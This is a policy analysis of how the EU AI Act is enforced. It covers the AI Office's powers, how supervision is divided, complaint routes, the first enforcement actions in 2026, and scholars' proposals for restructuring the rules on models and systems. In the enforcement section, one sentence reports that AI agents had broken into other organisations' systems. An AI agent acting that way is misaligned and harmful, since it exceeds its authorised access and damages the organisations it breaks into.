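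Slides on the Omnibus proposal in the Council of the EU's files show that the Commission first wanted to specify its enforcement powers in a later implementing act. Lawmakers instead wrote most of them into the law as Articles 75a to 75d. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office can enter a company's premises in the Union, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check whether the inspection is arbitrary or excessive, but not whether it is necessary. Only the Court of Justice can review the legality of the AI Office's decision.

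The AI Office can also close a case by making a company's commitments binding, and reopen it if the company breaks them. Before it finds a breach, it must send the company its preliminary findings. It must publish its decisions on breaches and commitments and name the companies. To enforce an order, it can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, that is up to about €1.4 million a day.

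The AI Office cannot inspect premises or impose daily penalties in a case about a model. If OpenAI ignored an order about ChatGPT, the penalty could grow every day, but ignoring an order about the model inside ChatGPT would lead only to a fine under Article 101. This is odd, because the model rules deal with the larger dangers. It is probably because lawmakers drafted the powers over systems two years later and did not go back to the powers over models. The gap may be narrower in practice, because the AI Office can use what it finds in an inspection for any purpose of the Act, which seems to include a case about the model.

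### One hiring tool in four settings

Suppose it is 2028, the high-risk rules apply, and several employers use a tool that ranks job applicants. The Commission supervises the model the tool is built on in every case below.

| Who makes the tool and who uses it | Supervisor of the tool's provider | Supervisor of the employer |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer makes it, and a supermarket chain uses it | AI Office | National authority |
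| An outside firm makes it on the same model, and the chain uses it | National authority | National authority |
| A very large platform builds it in, and the chain uses it there | AI Office | National authority |
| The outside firm makes it, and a bank or police force recruits with it | National authority | National authority |

If a model's developer also makes a hiring tool from it, the AI Office can examine the two together. If the tool ranks women below equally qualified men, the Office can find out whether the bias comes from the model or from the way the developer adapted it, and can order a correction to either. If the bias amounts to a serious incident, the developer reports it to the AI Office, which must pass the information to the authority in the country where the developer or its representative is based. That may be Ireland even if all the rejected applicants were in Poland.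 Article 75 does not expressly require the AI Office to inform the Polish authority, though the general duty to cooperate may make up for this.

If an outside firm made the hiring tool, the national authority has the firm's documentation and hiring data, but the firm may know little about the model. If the authority has made every appropriate effort to get information about the model and still cannot complete its investigation without it, it can ask the AI Office. The AI Office must reply within 30 days, and it decides which information is relevant. If the fault is in the model, the authority can act against the tool, but it would have to ask the Commission to act against the model's developer. The model may cause the same bias in other firms' tools.

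**Built into a very large platform.** A professional network that adds the tool to its recruitment pages comes under the AI Office even if it uses somebody else's model. The European Union justifies this in Recital 32 by the reach of such platforms and the Commission's existing role under the Digital Services Act. If the network bought the tool from the outside firm, the firm also seems to come under the AI Office for the copy on the platform, because the Office's authority covers providers of systems integrated into such platforms. A national authority would still supervise the identical copy that the firm sold to the supermarket chain.

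When an organisation in a regulated sector uses the tool, its usual supervisor is not automatically responsible for enforcement. A bank that uses the tool to recruit cashiers is not using it in direct connection with a financial service, so the financial supervisor is probably not responsible. It would be responsible if the bank used AI to score loan applicants. Similarly, the rule on data protection authorities covers police use of high-risk AI for law enforcement, but recruiting officers is an employment matter.

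The exception for systems that banks, police forces and border authorities provide has a drafting problem. It applies only to systems that fall under Article 74(6), which concerns financial institutions alone, so read literally it does not cover the police. Lawmakers probably meant to refer to the provision on policing as well. The mistake has little effect for now, because the exception matters only to a police force that develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. When a model's developer sells a crime-analysis tool to the police, the AI Office supervises the developer, while the data protection authority or a similar body supervises the police.

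### Is the division defensible?

The Act sets the same duties for all the hiring tools, even though different supervisors enforce them. Supervisors could still treat similar risks differently in practice if they don't apply the rules in the same way.

The best argument for the division is that whoever can find the cause of a fault should be the supervisor. The Commission already holds the model's documentation, so having it also supervise the developer's own products avoids a second investigation by officials who would have to ask it for the same files. National authorities are better placed to supervise employers because they know the local language and labour market, and because there are far too many employers for an office in Brussels to supervise.

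This argument does not justify treating the developer's tool and the outside firm's tool differently. The two tools may use the same model and compete for the same customers, but only the developer can deal with a single office for both its model and its product. The outside firm may have to deal with authorities in every country where it sells. If the developer buys the firm, the AI Office takes over supervision of the tool, even if the tool itself is unchanged. Ownership does show who holds the information, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous a hiring tool is.

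Giving the AI Office responsibility for every tool built on a general-purpose model would remove the inconsistency, but the office would then supervise a large part of the software market. A less drastic solution is to improve cooperation on tools built by outside firms. The 30-day procedure now covers only high-risk systems, so an authority investigating a companion app built on another firm's model has no comparable right to information.

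The division also affects bodies that protect fundamental rights. Under the amended Article 77, an equality body requests documents about a tool from the relevant market surveillance authority. According to the Council slides, the AI Office has the same duties to cooperate with these bodies when it acts as that authority. A national equality body may therefore have to ask the AI Office for documents about the developer's tool and an authority in its own country for documents about the outside firm's.

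### Who can complain, and about what

Under Article 85 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*), anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act can complain to the relevant market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article does not entitle the complainant to a decision. A rejected applicant can complain about both the supermarket chain and the tool's provider.

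The AI Office has an online form for complaints about the systems it supervises. According to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, complainants must identify themselves and name the country where the incident occurred. If the case belongs to a national authority, the AI Office can forward it with the complainant's consent. Forwarding helps because an applicant will often not know whether the company that made the tool also made the model.

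The form excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties of model providers. Only downstream providers have a formal right to complain about those articles, under Article 89(2). The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires them to show that they qualify, give reasons and provide enough information for an assessment. If the Commission opens proceedings because of such a complaint, it must let the complainant comment before closing them without a decision, a right that Article 85 does not mention.

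| Person or firm | Can complain about a system | Can complain about a model provider's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected job applicant | Yes | No |
| Novelist whose book may be in the training data | Yes | No |
| Firm that built its tool on the model | Yes | Yes |
| Engineer at the model's developer | Yes | Through the whistleblower tool |

The novelist's case is the hardest to justify, because the copyright duties in Article 53 exist largely to benefit people like the novelist. If a developer publishes no summary of its training content, the novelist can write to the AI Office but cannot file a formal complaint, while a software firm with no interest in copyright can.

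It is reasonable to let only firms that build on a model complain about it. They can tell whether the developer's documentation is adequate, while most members of the public encounter the model only inside a product. If anyone could complain, the AI Office might also receive more complaints than it could handle. But these firms depend on the developer for their product and cannot complain anonymously, so a small firm may well decide not to risk a dispute with its only supplier.

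The AI Office's whistleblower tool partly compensates for this. Help Net Security reports that people with a professional connection to a model provider, such as engineers and contractors, can use it to submit reports and answer questions anonymously. The AI Office can also open an investigation on its own initiative, so a persuasive letter from an author or a charity may still lead to one.

### The first months of enforcement

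The AI Office gained its powers over model providers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The Commission confirmed the requests at its midday briefing on 1 September, according to the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web.

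Some of the requests covered safety and security, including independent evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. Mondaq reports that Commissioner Virkkunen confirmed that the recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The others covered copyright and training data, and went to companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Mondaq counts more than 30 companies in this second group alone, while the news service MLex gives the same figure for all recipients, in the United States, Europe and Asia.

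According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information". The title is confusing because under Article 75a, which applies to systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request, although it can be fined for a misleading reply. Model providers receive their requests under Article 91 and can be fined for not answering.

The choice of recipients fits the AI Office's stated preference for dialogue. The European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and expected them to continue after August. Companies that stayed away from the talks received formal letters about copyright, which gives others a reason to cooperate. The safety requests suggest that leading developers can face formal questions even if they cooperate. Before the AI Office's powers took effect, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argued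 that the first months would shape whether providers take the Code of Practice seriously or treat it as a voluntary gesture.

On 11 September, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. This was true of the Commission's powers over models, but the high-risk rules still do not apply. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) also reports that the Commission would not comment on which versions of the models were available in the EU. This matters because it can recall a model only if that model is on the Union market.

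A recall seems unlikely any time soon. As of early December, the Commission appears to have announced no fines or recalls under the model rules. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and said an order to stop using a system could hurt a business more than a fine.

The Commission is still writing the procedure for cases about systems. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes a draft implementing regulation that the Commission published on 12 October. The AI Office would have five years to impose a fine, but any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. Companies under investigation could see the AI Office's file only through outside advisers. The consultation closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned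 to adopt the regulation by the end of the year.

The August regulation on models similarly lets only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts see unredacted files. The two procedures are therefore similar, but a company facing one case about its model and another about its chatbot will have to follow both, even though the same office handles the two cases.

The AI Office's capacity may limit enforcement more than its legal powers do. The Omnibus added a duty to give it adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so its funding still depends on the EU budget. Recital 29 calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise but sets no number. The office's workload is also growing, because it has to assess the replies to its August requests, supervise AI on the largest platforms and answer national authorities within four months.

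The AI Office can get some outside help. Members of the scientific panel can evaluate models for the Commission without a separate selection procedure, and national authorities can carry out inspections for the office in their own countries. In cases about systems, the office can also recover the cost of an investigation from a company that broke the rules. Fines go into the general EU budget.

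## How have scholars proposed to rebuild the structure?

Better enforcement does not help where the Act imposes no duty. Academics, think tanks and companies have therefore proposed changes to the rules themselves. Some would replace the two sets of rules with one. Others would keep both and fix them, or add duties for the companies in between. Several proposals date from 2023, before negotiators agreed on Chapter V, and parts of them are now law.

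Three cases help to compare them:

- a security firm's program that finds weaknesses in software, built on a general-purpose model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the level at which the compute presumption starts;
- an AI agent that pays a small company's invoices and negotiates prices with its suppliers, neither of which is a listed high-risk use;
- a tool for ranking job applicants, which the developer of a systemic-risk model builds and sells itself.

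At present, the program and the agent largely escape both sets of rules, while the hiring tool will fall under both from December 2027.

### One set of rules instead of two

In autumn 2023, negotiators were discussing a "tiered approach", with basic duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for "very capable" models and widely used general-purpose systems. Google opposed this in an October position paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. Google asked lawmakers to regulate general-purpose AI only in high-risk applications, arguing that safety and effects on people's rights depend on how a product uses the model. For the most advanced models, it suggested a code of practice drawn up by the Commission with industry and AI experts. In today's Act, Google's proposal would mean deleting Articles 51 to 55 and keeping the codes of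 practice in Article 56 without binding duties behind them.

Google has an interest in this design, because it sells models to other firms and rules on uses alone would place most of the duties on those firms' products. But its criticism of size thresholds is good. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can pose different risks if only one developer cleans its data and keeps testing the model for safety after release. Google also objected to counting users, since a model with few users can have large effects if those users make decisions in critical sectors, while millions may use another model for trivial tasks. It preferred something like crash tests, which judge the finished car regardless of how it was made. If lawmakers insisted on a special tier, Google wanted them to define it by performance in tests.

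This fallback shows the weakness of the main proposal. Google conceded that the Act should leave room to cover some risks that do not depend on a particular use. It also noted that a less capable model may be riskier if its developer releases it in a form that lets users remove the safety filters. Rules confined to high-risk applications would cover neither problem. They would not apply to the security firm's program, and a voluntary code for the most advanced models would probably leave it out too. Google admitted that the tests it preferred were still immature and wanted voluntary codes to settle the details, which would have given companies a say in which of their own models counted as risky.

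Two other critics, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published the paper, which Ball co-wrote before joining the US government's Office of Science and Technology Policy.

Applied to the AI Act, this idea would replace the test for models in Article 51 with a test for companies, such as minimum yearly spending on AI research. The duties in Article 55 could then extend to everything a company develops. The AI Office would no longer have to decide whether a distilled or fine-tuned version counts as a new model, or check how much compute went into it. The duties could also cover models that a company keeps for its own engineers, which Chapter V probably does not. The Code of Practice already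 moves slightly in this direction, because each signatory writes a safety framework for the company as well as a report on each model.

Regulating developers according to how much they spend works only as long as dangerous models come from companies that spend a lot. Distillation makes this doubtful, because a small company can train a strong model on a bigger rival's outputs and would then have no duties. A law on developers would also not cover a supermarket chain that misuses a hiring tool. The EU would still need rules on uses, so it would again have two sets. The line between them might be easier to draw, because it is usually clearer which company built something than whether a modified model is a new one.

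### Repairs to the present text

Ebers thinks that the model rules contradict a risk-based approach, but that the Commission can repair the Act without new legislation. Ebers argues that much of the Act's wording leaves room for interpretation, and that the Commission can add to or amend other parts through guidelines, delegated acts, technical standards and codes. The Commission must also make these repairs, in Ebers's view, because recital 26 calls for rules that fit the risk and the EU treaties forbid burdens heavier than necessary.

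Ebers proposes weighing an AI system's benefits separately against its risks. The Act already requires the Commission to consider benefits when it adds a use to Annex III, but only as one item in a long list. Separate weighing matters for medical AI, for example, because an opaque neural network may be more accurate than a simpler program whose reasoning a doctor can follow. EU law on medical devices allows a manufacturer to justify a risk by a greater benefit, but it is unclear whether the AI Act does.

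Ebers would also require solid evidence and a published method for every high-risk category. The Act requires "concrete and reliable evidence" only when the Commission changes the conditions for exempting a listed system. For models, Ebers would have the Commission supplement or replace the compute threshold with benchmarks, and work with developers, national authorities and civil society on a common method for identifying systemic risks.

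Delegated acts are attractive because they are fast. One can enter into force a few months after the Commission adopts it, whereas the AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law. But the Commission has had these powers since August 2024 and has left the compute threshold unchanged. Some of the proposed changes may also exceed these powers, since a power to add benchmarks is a weak basis for abolishing the threshold.

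The Commission could not do much about the agent either, because paying invoices and negotiating prices belong to none of the eight areas in Annex III, and only lawmakers can add an area. If Ebers is right that nobody can write precise standards for a model without a fixed use, better benchmarks will not solve that problem.

Hacker and colleagues instead propose that lawmakers rewrite a few lines of the Act. Article 3(65) would define systemic risk without mentioning the most advanced models or the Union market. A separate provision would state which models fall under the heavier duties, and could identify them by training compute, a benchmark score, the release date or the size of the company. Leaving a model out of this group would no longer imply that it is safe, only that lawmakers had chosen to concentrate on others.

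Some scholars propose four questions for deciding whether a risk is systemic: how large and widespread the harm could be, whether it damages society beyond the sum of individual injuries, whether it can be reversed, and whether a failure can spread in ways that are hard to predict. Two of their examples show how this would change a developer's work. In one, a leading language model has a bias that reappears in many separate products for hiring, lending and content moderation. In the other, several companies train different models on similar data, and all the models fail in the same way at the same time. A developer can look for the bias, but only somebody who sees several companies' models can find the shared weakness, so the AI Office would have to do some of the work.

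The proposal also covers models built into large platforms. Under Recital 118, a Digital Services Act risk assessment is usually presumed to be enough for them. Hacker and colleagues accept this only if the assessment covers how the platform and the model affect each other. For Microsoft's Bing, for example, it would have to cover how the search engine spreads the model's errors to large numbers of readers.

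Separating the definition from the threshold would remove a confusion, but lawmakers would still have to choose a threshold. If they kept 10^25 FLOP, the security firm's program would still not be covered. If they set a fixed score on a test of hacking skill, they could cover the program's model, and it would stay covered when stronger models appeared. Hacker and colleagues would widen the definition of systemic risk to include mass discrimination, false information and damage to the climate. A developer or a small AI Office that has to assess all of these together with biological weapons may examine each less carefully.

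### Duties between the model and the product

Carey considers a more direct way to close the "blind spot" between models and systems. Lawmakers could place greater duties on firms that build on or fine-tune systemic-risk models. Carey discusses the idea in only a few sentences, offers no draft text, and immediately raises the burden on small firms as an objection.

If the duties depended on the class of the model, the maker of a companion app could also avoid them by switching to a slightly weaker model, although the app would still affect lonely users in much the same way. The museum chatbot that only discusses paintings would have new duties for no good reason. A lighter version could have firms briefly review what their product adds to the model, such as memory, tools or access to accounts, much like the consequence scanning that Hacker and Holweg propose for modified models. The museum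 could finish this review in an afternoon, and the agent's provider would have to consider the agent's access to a bank account.

Meyers and colleagues point out that the Act assumes a chain in which one firm makes the model, another makes the product and a third uses it. In practice, a product may combine several models with cloud services and outside software, sometimes only for the length of one user's request. They therefore propose "value-chain neutrality", meaning that the law should not favour one way of organising the work over another without a good reason.

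Meyers and colleagues would put one company in charge until a product goes on sale. After that, they argue, harm often takes forms that nobody foresaw, and fixed roles encourage companies to blame each other. They therefore want lawmakers to adopt a general principle that every company involved must make sure that it and the others have the information they need to meet their duties and resolve incidents. The AI Office would issue guidance on what this means for particular kinds of risk. Meyers and colleagues also want a way to settle disputes, since the Act's provisions on monitoring do not state what happens when one company withholds information from another.

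Under this principle, in the earlier example of two companion apps on the same ordinary model, the first start-up would have to tell the model's developer about the user's death, and the developer would have to warn the second start-up. For wider warnings, Meyers and colleagues suggest a shared database of incidents, which industry would set up and the Commission could provide if industry did not. Cybersecurity has a similar system, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, which gives each known software flaw its own identifier so that everyone knows which flaw a warning is about. American aviation has a central exchange for safety reports. The database would need safeguards, including time for a developer to fix a fault before criminals can read about it, and clear rules so that rivals can share safety information without breaking competition law.

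The principle is hard to enforce. If ten companies each hold a small part of the explanation for an accident, it is difficult to decide which to fine for keeping quiet. The principle also takes effect mainly after harm has occurred, which is too late if criminals use the security firm's program to shut down a hospital.

The paper's backers, which include Amazon, Microsoft, the company TCS and the Belgian regulator IBPT, also have interests in the matter, though Meyers and colleagues write that the views are their own. Amazon and Microsoft run platforms that offer other developers' models, and a law with fewer fixed roles is less likely to give those platforms detailed duties of their own. But the proposal doesn't simply follow that interest, because it would also have the platforms help spread news of incidents.

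An older plan, proposed by Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer in 2023, also relied on cooperation. It had three layers of duties: minimum standards for all large generative models, the high-risk rules for high-risk uses, and cooperation between the companies along the chain. They wanted the law to focus more on concrete applications than on the model. The Act now has a version of each layer, in Article 53, the high-risk rules and Article 25 respectively. Lawmakers also added a stricter class for the most capable models, which the plan lacked. Without that class, neither the minimum standards nor the cooperation would require anyone to test whether a model could help with weapons.

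### A category of its own, or no categories

Within three months of ChatGPT's launch, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023) argued in *ChatGPT and the AI Act* that the draft Act's way of sorting systems by risk was too limited for generative AI, because so many people use these systems and they have no particular purpose. In the version republished by the research programme AlgoSoc, they explain the scale by noting that anyone with ordinary communication skills can use the output and that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on 300 billion words, from personal data to news and literature.

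Helberger and Diakopoulos proposed treating general-purpose AI as a category of its own, with a general level of risk. They argued that nobody can sort such a system into "high-risk" or "not high-risk", that its future risks are unpredictable, and that companies end up dividing responsibility for the risks among themselves in private. Open Future's *Helberger and Diakopoulos on the AI Act and ChatGPT* (2023) reports that they looked to the Digital Services Act as a model for the duties, since it makes the largest platforms mitigate systemic risks.

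Lawmakers have adopted about half of this, because Chapter V creates a separate category for general-purpose models. The Act also defines general-purpose systems, such as ChatGPT, but attaches almost no duties to them. To adopt the rest, lawmakers would have to add a chapter requiring providers of these systems to keep looking for risks, whatever people used the systems for. That would suit an agent sold for every kind of office work. It would suit the invoice agent less well, because its provider could avoid the category by describing it as a tool for paying bills. A chapter covering every general-purpose system would also be very broad. If lawmakers narrowed it with a minimum number of users, as in the Digital Services Act, it would no longer cover a small provider whose agent has access to many companies' money.

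In a 2024 paper, Claudio Novelli and co-authors put less weight on categories and propose judging a system's risk in concrete scenarios, using a method adapted from the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. An assessor considers the hazard, how many people or things are exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and how well the people in charge can respond. A proportionality test then weighs the risk against the other values at stake, such as the benefits of using the system.

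The invoice agent shows what this adds. Suppose it makes 2,000 payments a month, of €3,000 on average, and sends 1 in 1,000 to the wrong account:

2,000 × 0.001 × €3,000 = €6,000 in misdirected payments a month

Now suppose a person has to approve every payment above €500 and catches all the mistakes among them. The other 1,600 payments average €200:

1,600 × 0.001 × €200 = €320 a month

The software and its tier under the Act are the same in both cases. Only the response has changed, and this cuts the expected loss by almost 95 per cent. Neither a list of uses nor a count of training compute can reflect this reduction.

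Most of this would not require amending the Act. Providers could use scenarios to show that a listed system poses no significant risk, and companies could use them in their own risk management. Since signatories of the Code already write scenarios for systemic risks, the two sets of rules would share a method.

The difficulty is deciding when a company must write scenarios. If every provider had to, the requirement would cover even the makers of spam filters. If only providers of listed systems had to, the agent would again be left out. A company that writes its own scenarios may also choose mild ones, and its customers could not tell in advance whether a product will count as high-risk. A list is cruder, but a firm that sells hiring software can quickly see that its product is on it.

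### The three cases compared

The table applies each proposal to the three cases. Some entries are extrapolations, because few of the proposals come with draft articles.

| Proposal | Program on a strong model below the compute line | Agent in no listed use | Developer's own hiring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Act today | Heavier duties only if the model matches the best or the Commission designates it | Transparency duties | Both sets of rules, from December 2027 |
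| Google: rules on uses only | None | Transparency duties | High-risk rules only |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan: rules for large developers | Duties if a large developer made the model | Duties if a large developer provides the agent | Duties for the company, but bias in hiring needs other rules |
| Ebers: corrections by the Commission | Possibly heavier duties, through new benchmarks | No change | Both sets, perhaps with lighter requirements |
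| Hacker and colleagues: separate definition and threshold | Depends on the threshold | No change | Both sets, with discrimination assessed under each |
| Carey: duties for products on systemic-risk models | No change | New duties if the model has systemic risk | New duties on top of both sets |
| Meyers and colleagues: shared duties to inform | Information after incidents; perhaps heavier duties if the test relies less on compute | Information after incidents | Little change, since one company holds the information |
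| Hacker, Engel and Mauer: three layers | Minimum standards | Minimum standards for the model | Minimum standards and high-risk rules |
| Helberger and Diakopoulos: a separate category | Duty to look for risks in the model | Same duty, if the agent is general-purpose | High-risk rules, and duties for the model |
| Novelli and co-authors: concrete scenarios | Depends on what criminals could do with it | Depends on its permissions and on human checks | Depends on its safeguards and on who applies |

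The case of the hiring tool is a weak reason to rebuild the Act. Nearly every proposal would apply the high-risk rules to it, and the proposals differ mainly in how much other work its developer would have to do. Google's version would require the least, but it would drop the evaluation of a model that other firms' tools may also use. Letting one test report serve both sets of rules would avoid much of the duplicated work without removing any protection.

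The program and the agent need different changes. Rules on the model can help with the program if lawmakers define dangerous skills by a fixed standard instead of by comparison with the best models. They help little with the agent, whose danger comes from its permissions. A fixed test of dangerous skills, which the proposal to separate the definition from the threshold would allow, therefore combines well with a short review of what a product adds to its model and a duty to pass on warnings. All three changes would fit into the present structure. Proposals to replace the structure leave more gaps, because rules on uses alone miss the program and rules on large developers miss whatever small companies build.

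None of the proposals deals with the exemption for hiring tools that companies sell before the high-risk rules start. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Green MEP Sergey Lagodinsky, who calls the exemption a loophole and sees an incentive for companies to market riskier systems early, because the rules impose the most duties on those systems. To close it, lawmakers would have to set a date by which old systems must comply, as they did for old models and for systems that public authorities use.

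### What lawmakers did instead

EU lawmakers have twice passed up the chance to choose a single set of rules, in the December 2023 deal and in the Omnibus. According to *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a note by the law firm Kennedys, the Commission's Omnibus proposal concentrated on timing and administration and left the Act's risk-based structure, its categories of systems and the main duties for them unchanged. Parliament and the Council went further by adding the ninth prohibition, but they also kept Chapter V separate from the high-risk rules.

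Critics of the Omnibus disagree about what was wrong with it. Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that it postponed the deadlines without fixing the faults in the Act's design. The technical standards are meant to suit sectors as different as healthcare and policing, so a standard that works in one may mean little in another. Too few bodies are qualified to assess a product under several EU laws at once. It remains unclear how national authorities and the AI Office will work together in practice. A company that could not comply because a standard was missing may still be unable to comply when the new deadline arrives. Raposo makes an exception for the ban on sexual deepfakes, where lawmakers identified a specific problem and fixed it.

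Raposo also criticises the compute threshold, because only a few frontier developers can judge with confidence whether a model crosses it. This is the least persuasive of the complaints. A start-up that trains a model with a thousandth of 10^25 FLOP does not need a precise figure to know that it is below the threshold, and most companies that do need one can calculate it. A better objection is that the threshold measures the wrong thing. Raposo's broader point is persuasive, though. Complicated rules favour companies with enough lawyers, money and time, and fundamental rights are no safer if nobody applies the rules consistently.

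*The AI Omnibus*, a joint analysis by AlgorithmWatch and other European organisations, makes the opposite criticism. It argues that the Commission should not have reopened the Act before some of its main safeguards applied, and that it should have provided guidance, money and standards on time but instead used "simplification" to deregulate. Bram Vranken of the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory told Soares that one Commission consultation on AI policy had 11 or 12 participants, all but one of them from industry.

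A commentary on the European-law site Jean Monnet Saar makes a third complaint, which both camps could accept, that the proposal's method is piecemeal. The Commission collected specific difficulties from stakeholders in workshops and turned them into very technical amendments, which even specialists found hard to interpret. This method suits a missing deadline or an unclear form, but it is unlikely to improve the relationship between the two sets of rules. Companies come to workshops with problems about their own duties, and no single company sees a gap between model and product as its own problem.

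The next opportunity for reform is a "digital fitness check" of the combined effect of the EU's digital laws. According to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, the Commission is preparing the check and plans to adopt it in the first quarter of 2027. It could deal with the overlap between the AI Act and the Digital Services Act more easily than the Omnibus could. But because it focuses on the combined burden of many laws, it may pay more attention to duplicated duties than to missing ones.

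The Act also requires the Commission to review it. In the version adopted in 2024, Article 112 calls for a report by 2 August 2028 on whether Annex III needs new areas and whether supervision works. The Commission must then report on the whole Act by 2 August 2029, including on whether the EU needs a separate agency to enforce it. Lawmakers set these dates when they expected the high-risk rules to start in 2026 and 2027. After the postponement, the first report is due the day those rules begin to apply to medical devices and other regulated products, and eight months after they begin to apply to hiring tools. By then, the Commission will have three years of experience with the duties on models but very little with the high-risk rules.
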